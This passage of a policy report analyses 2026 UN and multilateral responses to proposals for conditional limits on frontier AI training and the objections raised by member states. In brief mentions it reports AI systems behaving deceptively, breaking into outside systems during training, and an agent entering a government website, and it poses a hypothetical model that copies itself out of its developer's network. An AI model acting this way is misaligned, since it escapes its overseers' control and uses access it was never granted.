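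Guterres responded at a press conference on 16 September, a few days before world leaders gathered at the General Assembly. This was politically awkward because Trump had that week called the threat of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). The headline of CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) set Guterres against the president, but he could warn about the risk without calling for a halt to AI development.

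### The press conference of 16 September

"Some call for a pause. Many call for guardrails," Guterres told reporters. The UN usually uses *guardrails* to mean safety rules in general, which may or may not limit development. Guterres endorsed neither call, but he went on to say that the world must not ignore the "concerns" people had raised, especially the people building AI.

The Associated Press story in the Jamaica Gleaner blurs this distinction by saying, just after quoting his request for guardrails, that he was referring to Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown. He was certainly responding to the debate that Amodei had started, but in the quoted remarks he did not mention Amodei or the proposal.

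Guterres wanted countries to agree on how to develop AI safely, while "identifying when increasingly powerful systems may require stronger safeguards, or additional measures", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The word "or" suggests that additional measures differ from stronger safeguards. They could include a pause, a licence, a reporting duty or a liability law. Diplomats often choose vague wording like this so that nobody has to object. In 2002 the Security Council warned Iraq of "serious consequences", and its members then disagreed bitterly about whether that meant war.

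He warned that voluntary pauses will not address the problem if they are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied. "If we believe AI development should slow when risks become too great," he said, "we need more than good intentions." His objections concern how pauses are carried out, which suggests he thinks a pause might work if companies took it together, on equal terms, and let outsiders check. Amodei had asked for coordination, which would address the isolation, but a promise among companies would still be voluntary.

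The words "if we believe" leave open whether Guterres believes it himself. Speakers usually use such phrases about things they do believe, as in "if we believe in justice", so this is probably the nearest he has come to endorsing a slowdown. But he didn't say which risks would be too great, who would decide that, or how much development should then slow.

When a reporter asked Guterres whether the coming week would be the perfect opportunity for a summit on curbing AI's excesses, he said there wasn't time to prepare one properly. He said a serious international summit, with governments, companies, scientists and civil society taking part, made "full sense at the right moment". In the meantime, he wanted the countries at the frontier of AI to make contact, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails. Otherwise, he said, a "race to the bottom" could one day lead to a gigantic disaster.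 Governments could use common standards to stop a race to cut safety without slowing the race between companies for capability.

A few days later he compared AI with the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. According to BelTA's *Генсек ООН сравнил эпоху ИИ с периодом ядерного противостояния* (2026), he said that strategic rivals had recognised that they had to manage shared existential risks, and had built mechanisms to reduce misunderstandings, contain escalation and prevent catastrophe. He asked governments to open channels for dialogue and transparency precisely because they were rivals.

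The Cold War offers precedents for both kinds of agreement. In 1963 Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, which helped them talk in a crisis but did not limit any weapons. In 1972 they agreed to a cap, freezing the number of their long-range missile launchers. Guterres's description fits the hotline better than the freeze.

### What makes a limit conditional

A *conditional limit* on AI development is a rule under which developers must stop, slow or cap the making of more capable models if a stated condition holds, and until another stated condition releases them. It has to fit a sentence of this form:

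*If judge J finds that trigger T has occurred, developers must accept restriction C until release condition R.*

A capability threshold can trigger the restriction, but the restriction must apply to development. Otherwise, the rule is only a safety standard or a limit on use.

Aviation has a well-known example of this structure. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, national regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019. The American regulator let it fly again 20 months later, after approving Boeing's changes. The grounding restricted only the plane's use, so Boeing could legally have gone on building planes that nobody was allowed to fly.

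The General Assembly has itself recommended a conditional limit before. In its first resolution on driftnet fishing, in 1989, it recommended moratoriums by mid-1992, but accepted that a region could avoid or lift one if the countries concerned adopted effective conservation measures based on sound statistics.

The fishing rule was to apply unless someone supplied good evidence against it, which is stricter than letting aircraft fly until there is evidence of danger, as happened with Boeing's. CFG, a European think tank, took the stricter approach in its recommendations for the AI summit in South Korea. It proposed that the development of "long-term planning agents" should be "prohibited until proven safe". By this term it meant AI systems that devise and carry out complex strategies, guided partly by internal goals that their makers cannot see.

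Whether a ban requires proof of danger to begin or proof of safety to end matters most when tests are poor. CFG argued that current methods cannot clearly document or predict hidden goals. If that is right, the first kind of ban might never take effect and the second might never end. CFG's rule, though formally conditional, would therefore be close to a plain prohibition in practice, at least until scientists found better tests. It would also lead to disputes about which systems it covered, because a developer could deny that its agent had goals of its own.

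Guterres's wording in September resembles a conditional limit but does not specify its terms. "Increasingly powerful systems" is not a testable level. He did not say who would decide whether the condition had been met, and he gave no release condition. The "additional measures" might or might not restrict development.

### The red lines of 2025

A year before the developers asked to slow down, Bengio and more than 200 others asked governments for "red lines" that AI should never cross. Ressa announced the appeal during the Assembly's high-level week in September 2025. It was a campaign by outside organisations, though the setting made it easy to mistake for a UN document.

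The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warned that AI systems were gaining autonomy even though some had already behaved deceptively, and that meaningful human control would become harder in the coming years. It called for an international agreement, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. Governments had not started negotiating one by early December, so they will miss that deadline.

The Verge's *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm* gives two examples of the limits the signatories had in mind, which are that AI should not impersonate a human being or replicate itself. A rule against impersonation would not limit development, because a company could comply by making its chatbot disclose that it is an AI, and still train a model ten times larger. A rule against self-replication would limit development only if it forbade building an AI that is able to copy itself, because training would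 then have to stop before the model gained that ability. The appeal united so many people partly because it left such questions to governments.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a short statement at UN headquarters, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It uses "control" to mean that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, rather than to mean controls on who may build AI.

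The leaders made three requests.

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they deploy a model and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

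The signatories asked companies and governments for safety standards. Their request to UN members is high on the scale from warnings to halts because it combines verification with capability thresholds, but it only asked members to "explore" these measures. The signatories set no threshold, and the only response they proposed if one were crossed was a meeting. The UN's Advisory Body had already suggested a similar idea in 2024, that certain AI developments should start a formal process among states.

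None of the requests is for slower development, although the leaders described the problem as one of speed. They wrote that "rapid development" poses serious risks, and that scientists and executives were warning that the pace could outrun society's ability to manage the risks. They also welcomed "recently launched initiatives" to manage the risks of frontier technologies. Amodei's proposal, then nine days old, could count as one of these, but the wording is general enough that a leader who disliked the proposal could also sign it.

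The testing request also has a gap. The signatories mentioned the recent break-ins by AI systems, but these happened during training or testing, so a rule requiring tests before deployment would have come too late to prevent them. It might even have required the tests in which some of them happened.

The copy published on the day carries 22 signatures, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa, Kenya, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. France is not on the list, and neither is any other permanent member of the Security Council. The statement remains open to more leaders, and there are many potential signatories. At that year's high-level week, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with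 three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

Guterres welcomed the Call the same day, but news agencies disagreed about how far he went. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that he urged member states to explore the institution, whereas dpa-AFX reported only that he noted the request. His post on X, which Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes in full, supports dpa-AFX's version. In it he welcomed "the leadership" of Stubb and Støre in launching the Call, then described its purpose. He mentioned the institution and the thresholds but not the requests about testing and standards, so presumably he cared most about the first two.

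### Paris and Bridgetown

France launched its own initiative in November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments that signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The list did not include Google, Meta, any Chinese developer, or the American or Chinese governments. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron gave the totals as 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, dpa-AFX reported.

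This was not a UN text, although its signatories named the Call and the Security Council's September meeting among the efforts they were building on. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of non-sensitive test results, and confidential channels for whistleblowers. Governments and companies also agreed to share information about serious cyber incidents and cases in which AI escaped control.

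The promise to build fail-safe mechanisms bears more directly on development than anything in the Call. These mechanisms must be able to shut down the developers' models' operations, "including during training and internal use", and the examples given are "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns". A pause during training is a pause in development, at least for that model. But the companies did not commit to using the mechanisms at any particular point, so each decides for itself when to do so. The promise also covers only operations within a company's control, so it would not help with a model that had copied itself to somebody else's computers.

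The signatories accepted "strict compliance", throughout a model's life, with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. If a government added a halt to its standards, signatories in that country would already have promised to obey it. Macron wanted to go further and make market access conditional on agreement to the declaration's principles. That could influence a company that does not care about declarations, if enough large markets took part.

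The UN then held its own summit, co-hosted by Barbados, in Bridgetown on 23 November. It brought together the kinds of participants Guterres had asked for in September, but its organisers were not seeking a treaty or binding rules, as Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reported. Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Gill, his technology envoy, said the framework should help each country build its own ways of assessing those risks. Many countries have little to build on. Gill counted about 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

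Guterres said in his opening address that the summit was a chance to strengthen national approaches without assuming a one-size-fits-all model, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). This is sensible for most AI, since a hospital in Barbados and a bank in Singapore need different rules. But a conditional limit on frontier training is one of the few rules that must be the same everywhere, because a company facing a halt in one country could finish the training run in another.

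The summit's formal outcome, the Bridgetown Call to Action, concerned investment in poorer countries' AI capacity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also reports that the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. That initiative may be the Call from September or something like it. Guterres focused on what he called "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a small number of companies and people.

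Guterres took the same themes to the Security Council the next day. Xinhua reported that he asked for common baselines, independent oversight and "the safeguards those risks demand", and said that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account. Regulators in all three fields can refuse approval. A nuclear regulator can do so before construction begins, which is the closest parallel to refusing a training run. But Guterres emphasized accountability, and a company could meet that demand by paying for the harm it causes.

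At the September press conference, he had spoken of development slowing when risks become too great. In the reported passages of his November speeches, he spoke of safeguards rising with the risk but not of slowing development, and he assured the Bridgetown audience that taking the warnings seriously did not mean stopping innovation. He may have judged that states would be more likely to negotiate a framework if it didn't appear to slow development. Or he may have meant the September remark only as a criticism of the companies.

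### One model crosses the threshold

Suppose governments have agreed on a threshold for self-replication. A model crosses it if, in at least 20 of 100 attempts at a standard test, it copies itself to a computer outside the developer's network and keeps running for a day without human help. A company tests a half-trained model with 60 days of training left, and it succeeds 26 times.

| Question | Guterres's wording | The Call | A rule that halts training |
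|---|---|---|---|
| Who confirms the result? | He named nobody | The new institution might | Evaluators chosen in advance |
| What must the company do at once? | Nothing | Nothing | Stop the run and isolate the model |
| What do governments do? | Consider stronger safeguards or additional measures | Meet | Enforce the stop and judge the request for release |
| When may training continue? | It never stopped | It never stopped | When the company meets the release condition |

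Under Guterres's wording, the result shows that more "may" now be required. Somebody would then have to propose a measure, and people would argue about what "additional measures" means while the company kept training. If the company had signed the Paris Declaration, it could also press the switch that the declaration provides for, but nobody could force it to.

Under the Call, the institution would summon the states. The Security Council can gather within a day in an emergency, but a meeting with enough preparation to reach an agreement takes longer. Guterres thought a few days was too little time to organise a summit in September, and the Bridgetown summit took place 68 days after he said so. On that timetable, the model in the example would be finished eight days before the meeting.

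Negotiations might be slow. Guterres gave states a year to agree on even a non-binding framework. At the rates of progress the Scientific Panel cites, the length of software tasks that models can complete would grow three- to eightfold during a year of talks.

Under the halt rule, the company would stop that day and evaluators would repeat the test. Suppose the condition for lifting the halt is that the model fails to escape from an improved test environment in 1,000 attempts. The company could then resume in a few weeks if its engineers were good at isolation. If nobody could meet the condition, the rule would become an indefinite halt for models of that kind, and its drafters should decide beforehand whether they want that.

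The halt rule depends so heavily on one number that it has a technical problem that doesn't matter for the other two. A model with a true success rate of 18% is below a 20% threshold, but by luck it would score 20 or more in about a third of tests with 100 attempts. With 1,000 attempts and a threshold of 200, this would happen only about 6% of the time. A developer is tempted to err in the other direction, by repeating a failed test until it gets the score it wants or by not looking too hard for dangerous abilities. The company therefore can't judge its own model, and the evaluators need to fix the number of attempts before they start.

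### Whether a meeting is a limit

By the definition above, a threshold that only triggers a meeting of states is not a limit on development. It has a trigger, and perhaps someone to judge whether it has been crossed, but it doesn't restrict any developer. A company could cross it repeatedly without having to pause training. People disagree about whether such a threshold makes a real limit more likely.

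Its supporters have a good precedent in the ozone treaties. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research, share information and meet regularly, but set no limit on any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the production and consumption of the main ozone-destroying gases by the end of the century. They could act in two years partly because a forum already existed and its members had learned to trust the same science.

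An agreed AI threshold might work in the same way. Much of the work of writing a conditional limit is defining the trigger and the tests, and governments are more likely to do this if the result has no automatic consequences. They can then add a restriction with a short amendment. A verified crossing would also put pressure on them, because a president can dismiss a speech about runaway AI more easily than a finding that a particular model can copy itself and survive, made using a procedure his own government approved.

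The UN climate convention is a less encouraging precedent. Governments adopted it in 1992, also without binding cuts, and have met almost every year since 1995, but global carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half. A small number of companies made the ozone-depleting gases covered by the Montreal Protocol, and substitutes were on the way, whereas fossil fuels are used throughout the economy. Frontier AI is like the ozone case in having few producers, but more like the climate case in that no safe substitute exists and the producers' governments expect enormous gains.

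Opponents of the convening threshold can also point out that states met without one in 2026. The heads of the companies attended the Security Council's meeting on 23 September and the Council still took no decision, so the lack of a meeting was evidently not the obstacle. A formal threshold could make matters worse, because a government asked why it has not restrained a company could reply that the institution is considering the matter, and the company could say the same. If the first crossing of the threshold leads to a meeting without a result, the second will attract less attention.

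This objection seems right about a bare duty to meet, but it doesn't apply to every convening threshold, because the incentives depend on whether training continues during the talks. If it continues, anyone who wants it to continue gains from a long discussion. If it stops when the meeting is called, those who want it stopped could drag out the talks instead. A fixed period would deal with both problems. States could agree that crossing the threshold suspends further training of the model for 60 days, and that the suspension then lapses unless they extend it. That would be a mild conditional limit, and a government could accept it without committing itself to a long pause.

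Suspending one company would raise the problem of uneven pauses that Guterres described. If the company were 90 days ahead of its closest rival, a 60-day suspension would erase two-thirds of its lead, giving it a strong reason to hide the result. Suspending every developer whose models exceed a certain training compute would preserve their relative positions, but it would require inspectors in all of those companies from the first day, including those whose models had not crossed any capability threshold.

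The countries that signed the Call could adopt such a clause among themselves, but they host little frontier training, so the clause alone would stop almost none of it. Macron's idea of tying market access to agreed principles would give them some leverage over other countries. They could bar from their markets any model whose developer kept training it during a suspension. They would then lose access to some of the world's best models, while companies elsewhere kept using them.

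## Sovereignty, competition and access: the objections of member states

The United States and China have most of the world's large AI clusters, so they could make a suspension of frontier training effective. Neither country signed the September Call (Gulf News, *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*), and neither has asked the UN for a pause or a compute cap. Developing countries do not seem to have asked for either measure as a group.

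Some member states' objections apply to any limit on frontier AI development, while others apply only to limits that the UN would write or enforce. A government with only the second kind of objection might accept a limit that it had negotiated itself.

### The American case: sovereignty and the lead

In 2024 the United States was willing to work on AI through the UN. It drafted resolution 78/265, which had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. That December the British diplomat James Kariuki thanked the United States for its international leadership on AI governance (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*).

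Nine months later, under President Trump, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* observed that the United States was the only country to push back that week, and interpreted his speech as sceptical of even voluntary agreements. The United States also joined Russia in opposing two resolutions on the dangers of military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

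This reversed US policy toward the UN, but it did not change the US position on limiting AI development. Resolution 78/265 concerned the use of AI, and the Biden administration never asked the UN to cap training.

Trump put the new position to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI, according to Tulsa Today's *President Trump At The UN* (2026). He also announced that American documents would now call the technology "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. This is confusing, because when Trump's officials reject control of superintelligence, they mean AI in general, not just the future systems the word usually describes.

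Kratsios gave the better argument the next day. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he told the Council. "You should do the same for your people." MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he said Washington's existing work included testing new models with the leading developers and coordinating repairs to software vulnerabilities. He accepted international dialogue on AI but said that it "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026).

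His point about representation is strong. Americans could vote out members of Congress who passed a bad limit on AI, but they could do nothing about a bad Security Council decision once their own government had allowed it to pass. A Security Council limit would also cost American companies a lot, while costing most of the governments voting on it almost nothing.

But the same principle counts against leaving everything to national governments. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website. Australia's parliament cannot make a company in California test its models more safely, and Australians cannot vote there. Kratsios's rule gives each country a say over AI except when the AI comes from abroad. Guterres argues roughly the same thing, that national measures are insufficient because the risks cross borders, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’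 to control AI at UNGA speech*.

A treaty would also leave Americans with more control than the phrase "globalist scheme" implies, because it would need the president's signature and the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention this way in 1997 and has let international inspectors into its commercial chemical plants for more than twenty years.

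The second American objection is about China. Trump told the Assembly that "whoever wins AI" wins, and that the United States was ahead "by a lot" and would stay there. The usual answer is that a verified limit would bind China too. Verification addresses cheating, but the United States could lose its lead under a limit even if nobody cheated.

Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, and governments agree that for one year nobody may train a model more capable than today's best. Chinese developers could catch up in the first eight months, and the American lead would be gone four months before the ban ended. A complete freeze on training would preserve the lead, but China would have little reason to agree to it.

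The best reply is that winning the race helps only if the winner can control what it has built. If an AI system escapes from its developer, it doesn't matter much whether the developer was American or Chinese. The strength of this reply depends on the probability of losing control, which the Scientific Panel has declined to estimate. Someone who thinks it is one in a thousand will probably want to keep racing, but someone who thinks it is one in five should be willing to give up eight months.

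Trump's third objection is that the danger isn't real. Gulf News reported that he told the Assembly the people now warning about AI were the "very same people" who had said global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. A more careful version of the objection would be that predictions of technological disaster have a poor record, whereas the cost of stopping a valuable industry is certain. That is a reason to ask for good evidence, but it doesn't rebut the evidence from the summer's break-ins. Several of the people giving the warnings also run the companies that would lose money in a slowdown.

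Trump did not rule out all control. According to RedState's *Trump* (2026), he said that "we have to be careful" and that law enforcement would "rein things in if we have to", but moments later he promised to encourage AI and "not rein it in". Prosecutors mostly act after somebody has broken a law, which works for fraud but would be too late for a model that had already copied itself across the internet.

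### China's case: a UN role without a limit

China, by contrast, is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for an international institution under the UN (Caixin Global, *Humanity’s Fate Can’t Be Entrusted to Algorithms*, 2025). In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China hoped to host in Shanghai.

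At the Security Council in September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for a global governance system "based on consensus" as soon as possible. The Russian site CNews, in *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), reported this as a call for restrictions and said Guterres had taken Beijing's side. The remarks it quotes support neither claim. Fu wanted governments to give equal weight to development and safety, and Guterres had warned about AI's risks without backing either country's plan.

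Fu came closest to calling for a restriction when he discussed weapons. He asked states to be prudent in researching and using military AI and to ensure that humans always make the final decision, according to etnet's *中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). A year earlier, the vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, had told the Council that the world must prevent lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention (CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*). Under this report's definitions, these are limits on use. China did not back a pause or a cap for general-purpose models in any of these statements.

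Some Chinese scientists have been more alarmed than their diplomats. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Andrew Yao, one of the leaders of China's AI safety institute, as warning that large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough. He also called for attention to existential risks. MIRI is an American research group that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, so it was looking for encouraging signs. Yao is well connected and his warning is serious, but Beijing would still have to turn it into policy.

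China objects to most proposed rules because of who writes them. In 2023 its ambassador at the time, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" to obstruct other countries' technology, the South China Morning Post reported. Fu said in December 2024 that a few countries should not decide how the world governs AI (China Daily (2024)).

The complaint has some basis. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, tightening and loosening the rules several times. It therefore rejects a global limit on AI development while imposing its own limit on China. Chinese officials could easily see a worldwide cap drafted by Americans as the same policy with UN approval.

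Unlike export controls, an equal cap on the size of training runs would probably restrict American companies first. It would make part of their large advantage in computing power useless. In theory, this should appeal to China. It may have kept quiet because it hopes to take the lead itself, doesn't want foreign inspectors, or expects the United States to refuse anyway.

That last possibility makes China's support for the UN hard to interpret. Beijing risks little by praising global governance while Washington is certain to block it, and a system based on consensus would give China a veto too. China could have shown more commitment at little risk by signing the September Call, which only asked states to explore an institution, although it may have had other reasons not to sign a text written by two European governments.

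Chinese diplomats have also kept defending national choice. In 2023 China wanted AI norms that respect differences between countries, according to the summary in ETO AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023). In September 2026 Fu told the Council that every state has the right to choose its own AI technologies, products and services, as the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported in *Китай призова за развитие на изкуствения интелект в полза на човечеството*. That principle suits choosing a chatbot for schools, but a limit on frontier training would fail if one large country chose differently.

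Fu returned to the subject at the Council's open debate on 24 November, asking members to protect every country's right to the peaceful use of technology and warning them against stretching the idea of national security too far, according to the Egyptian site El Balad's *الصين: على البشرية استخدام التقنيات الناشئة وإدارتها بطريقة مسؤولة*. He still wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing technology. Together, his positions would give the UN a larger role and leave China's developers free to continue.

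### The developing countries' case: access

China often presents itself as speaking for developing countries, many of which have their own reasons to distrust a cap. The Group of 77 (G77) is a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that negotiate together at the UN, usually alongside China. At a summit in Havana in September 2023, it issued a declaration rejecting technological monopolies that hold back developing countries' progress. The declaration was about technology in general, but the complaint could easily apply to a rule that let existing AI leaders keep what they had.

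The Assembly addressed access in resolution 78/311, which it adopted by consensus on 1 July 2024. China introduced the text, titled "Enhancing International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence" (CGTN, *Ambassador Fu Cong introduces China-proposed AI resolution at UNGA*, 2024). Capacity-building means helping countries get the training, equipment and institutions they need. ABC News reported that the United States supported the resolution and that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, described it as complementary to the American one from March.

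Resolution 78/311 is not binding and does not forbid a limit on development, but its sponsors were worried that most countries have too little AI, which is the opposite of the problem a cap addresses. At a meeting on capacity-building in May 2025, Fu defended developing countries' right "to develop and utilize AI on an equal footing" (Zhang (2025), in *China stresses commitment to promoting AI governance*). A cap would leave them free to use AI, but the right to develop it is harder to reconcile with a cap that others have already exceeded.

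In the Security Council in September 2025, Guyana and Somalia warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria warned against using Africa as a "lab rat" for new technologies, according to the Stimson Center. They were describing dependence on foreign AI, which a badly designed cap on frontier AI development might make permanent.

By a rough estimate, a developer renting H100 chips at $2 an hour each would pay about $140 million for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same run will cost less than $9 million in ten years. A cap that now affects only a few very rich companies could then stop a university in Nairobi or Dhaka. Companies that had trained larger models before the cap might still be selling access to them.

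Developing countries have already accepted a similar bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. More than half a century later, the world still has about 12,000 nuclear warheads. A government that remembers this will want more than a promise to share AI's benefits later.

The best reply is that this objection applies to a permanent cap that exempts the leaders. A cap could expire after three years unless governments renewed it, and it could require companies to withdraw models that exceeded it. For now, it would stop almost nobody in the G77 except perhaps the Gulf states, which are building very large data centres. Existing tools for medicine and farming would keep working.

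Poor countries also have a strong interest in safety. They have few specialists to deal with an AI-assisted cyberattack, and no influence over the companies whose models might cause one. At least four G77 members signed the September Call: Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The Call promised access to expertise as well as stronger control, and a limit would probably need to offer both to win their votes.

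### Could the UN enforce a limit?

Even a government that wanted a limit might doubt that the UN could administer it. The Scientific Panel needed outside donors to finish its preliminary report, and inspecting data centres would require far more money and people. Together, the United States and China are assessed for about 42% of the UN's regular budget, so an inspectorate that displeased either one could soon be short of money.

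Expertise is also a problem, since most of the people who know how to test a frontier model or reconstruct a training run work for AI companies or a few governments. Speed is another problem. The Stimson Center points out that the UN designed many of its procedures "in an era of telegrams". A technical committee that needed a year to revise a compute threshold would always be regulating the previous generation of models.

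The objection about cost is the easiest of these to answer. The IAEA spends very roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on nuclear safeguards, which is close to the price of the single training run described above. AI inspectors would have fewer sites to visit, at least if they concentrated on the largest. Governments could easily pay for the inspections, or charge the developers a fee.

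The UN has also set up a technical inspectorate quickly before. In April 1991 the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent it many of its experts, and inspections began within a few months. But its work ended in 1998, and American officials soon admitted that the United States had used the inspections to spy on Iraq. China would remember this if the UN proposed to staff an AI inspectorate with engineers on loan from American companies, so the UN would find it much harder to win trust than to borrow expertise.

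The objection also applies more to the UN enforcing limits than to the UN writing them. The General Assembly called for an end to driftnet fishing without having inspectors on the high seas. It could likewise recommend a limit on AI, or approve a treaty, and leave verification to another body.

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue that the UN must still lead on AI. The UN's strongest qualification is that nearly every country belongs to it. Such broad membership matters less for a limit affecting ten companies in two countries than for rules that every government must apply, but it would matter more if frontier training spread to more countries.

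### If the United States and China agreed

So far the United States and China have taken only a small step together. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a narrow deal on AI incidents that they had been discussing before President Xi Jinping visited Washington on 24 September. The notification system under discussion would cover incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. At the White House, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, Hürriyet Daily News reported.

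The United States and China could probably extend the deal to other shared dangers. Remarks published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, mention AI-enabled cyber incidents that a rival might mistake for deliberate escalation, and the misuse of AI in biology. Agreements on these subjects would not limit AI development. The general trend is not encouraging either. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the two countries moving further apart that summer.

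Guterres seems to accept that the countries with the most advanced AI have to go first, since he directed his September requests for dialogue and common guardrails at them. Suppose they went much further and agreed on a compute cap that each could verify.

| Objection | What it counts against | After an American–Chinese deal |
|---|---|---|
| Voters cannot remove a global regulator (United States) | The UN as author | Disappears, since Washington would have negotiated the cap itself |
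| A limit would give up the lead (United States) | Any limit | Washington would have decided that the price was worth paying |
| The danger is exaggerated (United States) | Any limit | Washington would have had to change its mind first |
| A small club is imposing its rules (China) | Other countries as authors | Disappears for China and gets worse for everyone else |
| A cap would make the gap permanent (developing countries) | A limit without guaranteed access | Remains, and probably grows |
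| The UN lacks money, staff and skill | The UN as enforcer | Matters little until the cap has to cover other countries |

The deal would remove the objections to having the UN write the rule, mainly by leaving the UN out. That might be good enough for a few years, because the two countries dominate frontier training. It would become inadequate once a company could train a frontier model in a third country, and the two governments would then have to persuade others to accept a rule written without them.

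The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem with nuclear weapons. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to the terms and won firmer promises about peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament. The General Assembly commended the revised treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. France abstained, continued testing, and joined only in 1992. If the United States and China agreed to cap AI, the country in third place could similarly stay out and continue development.
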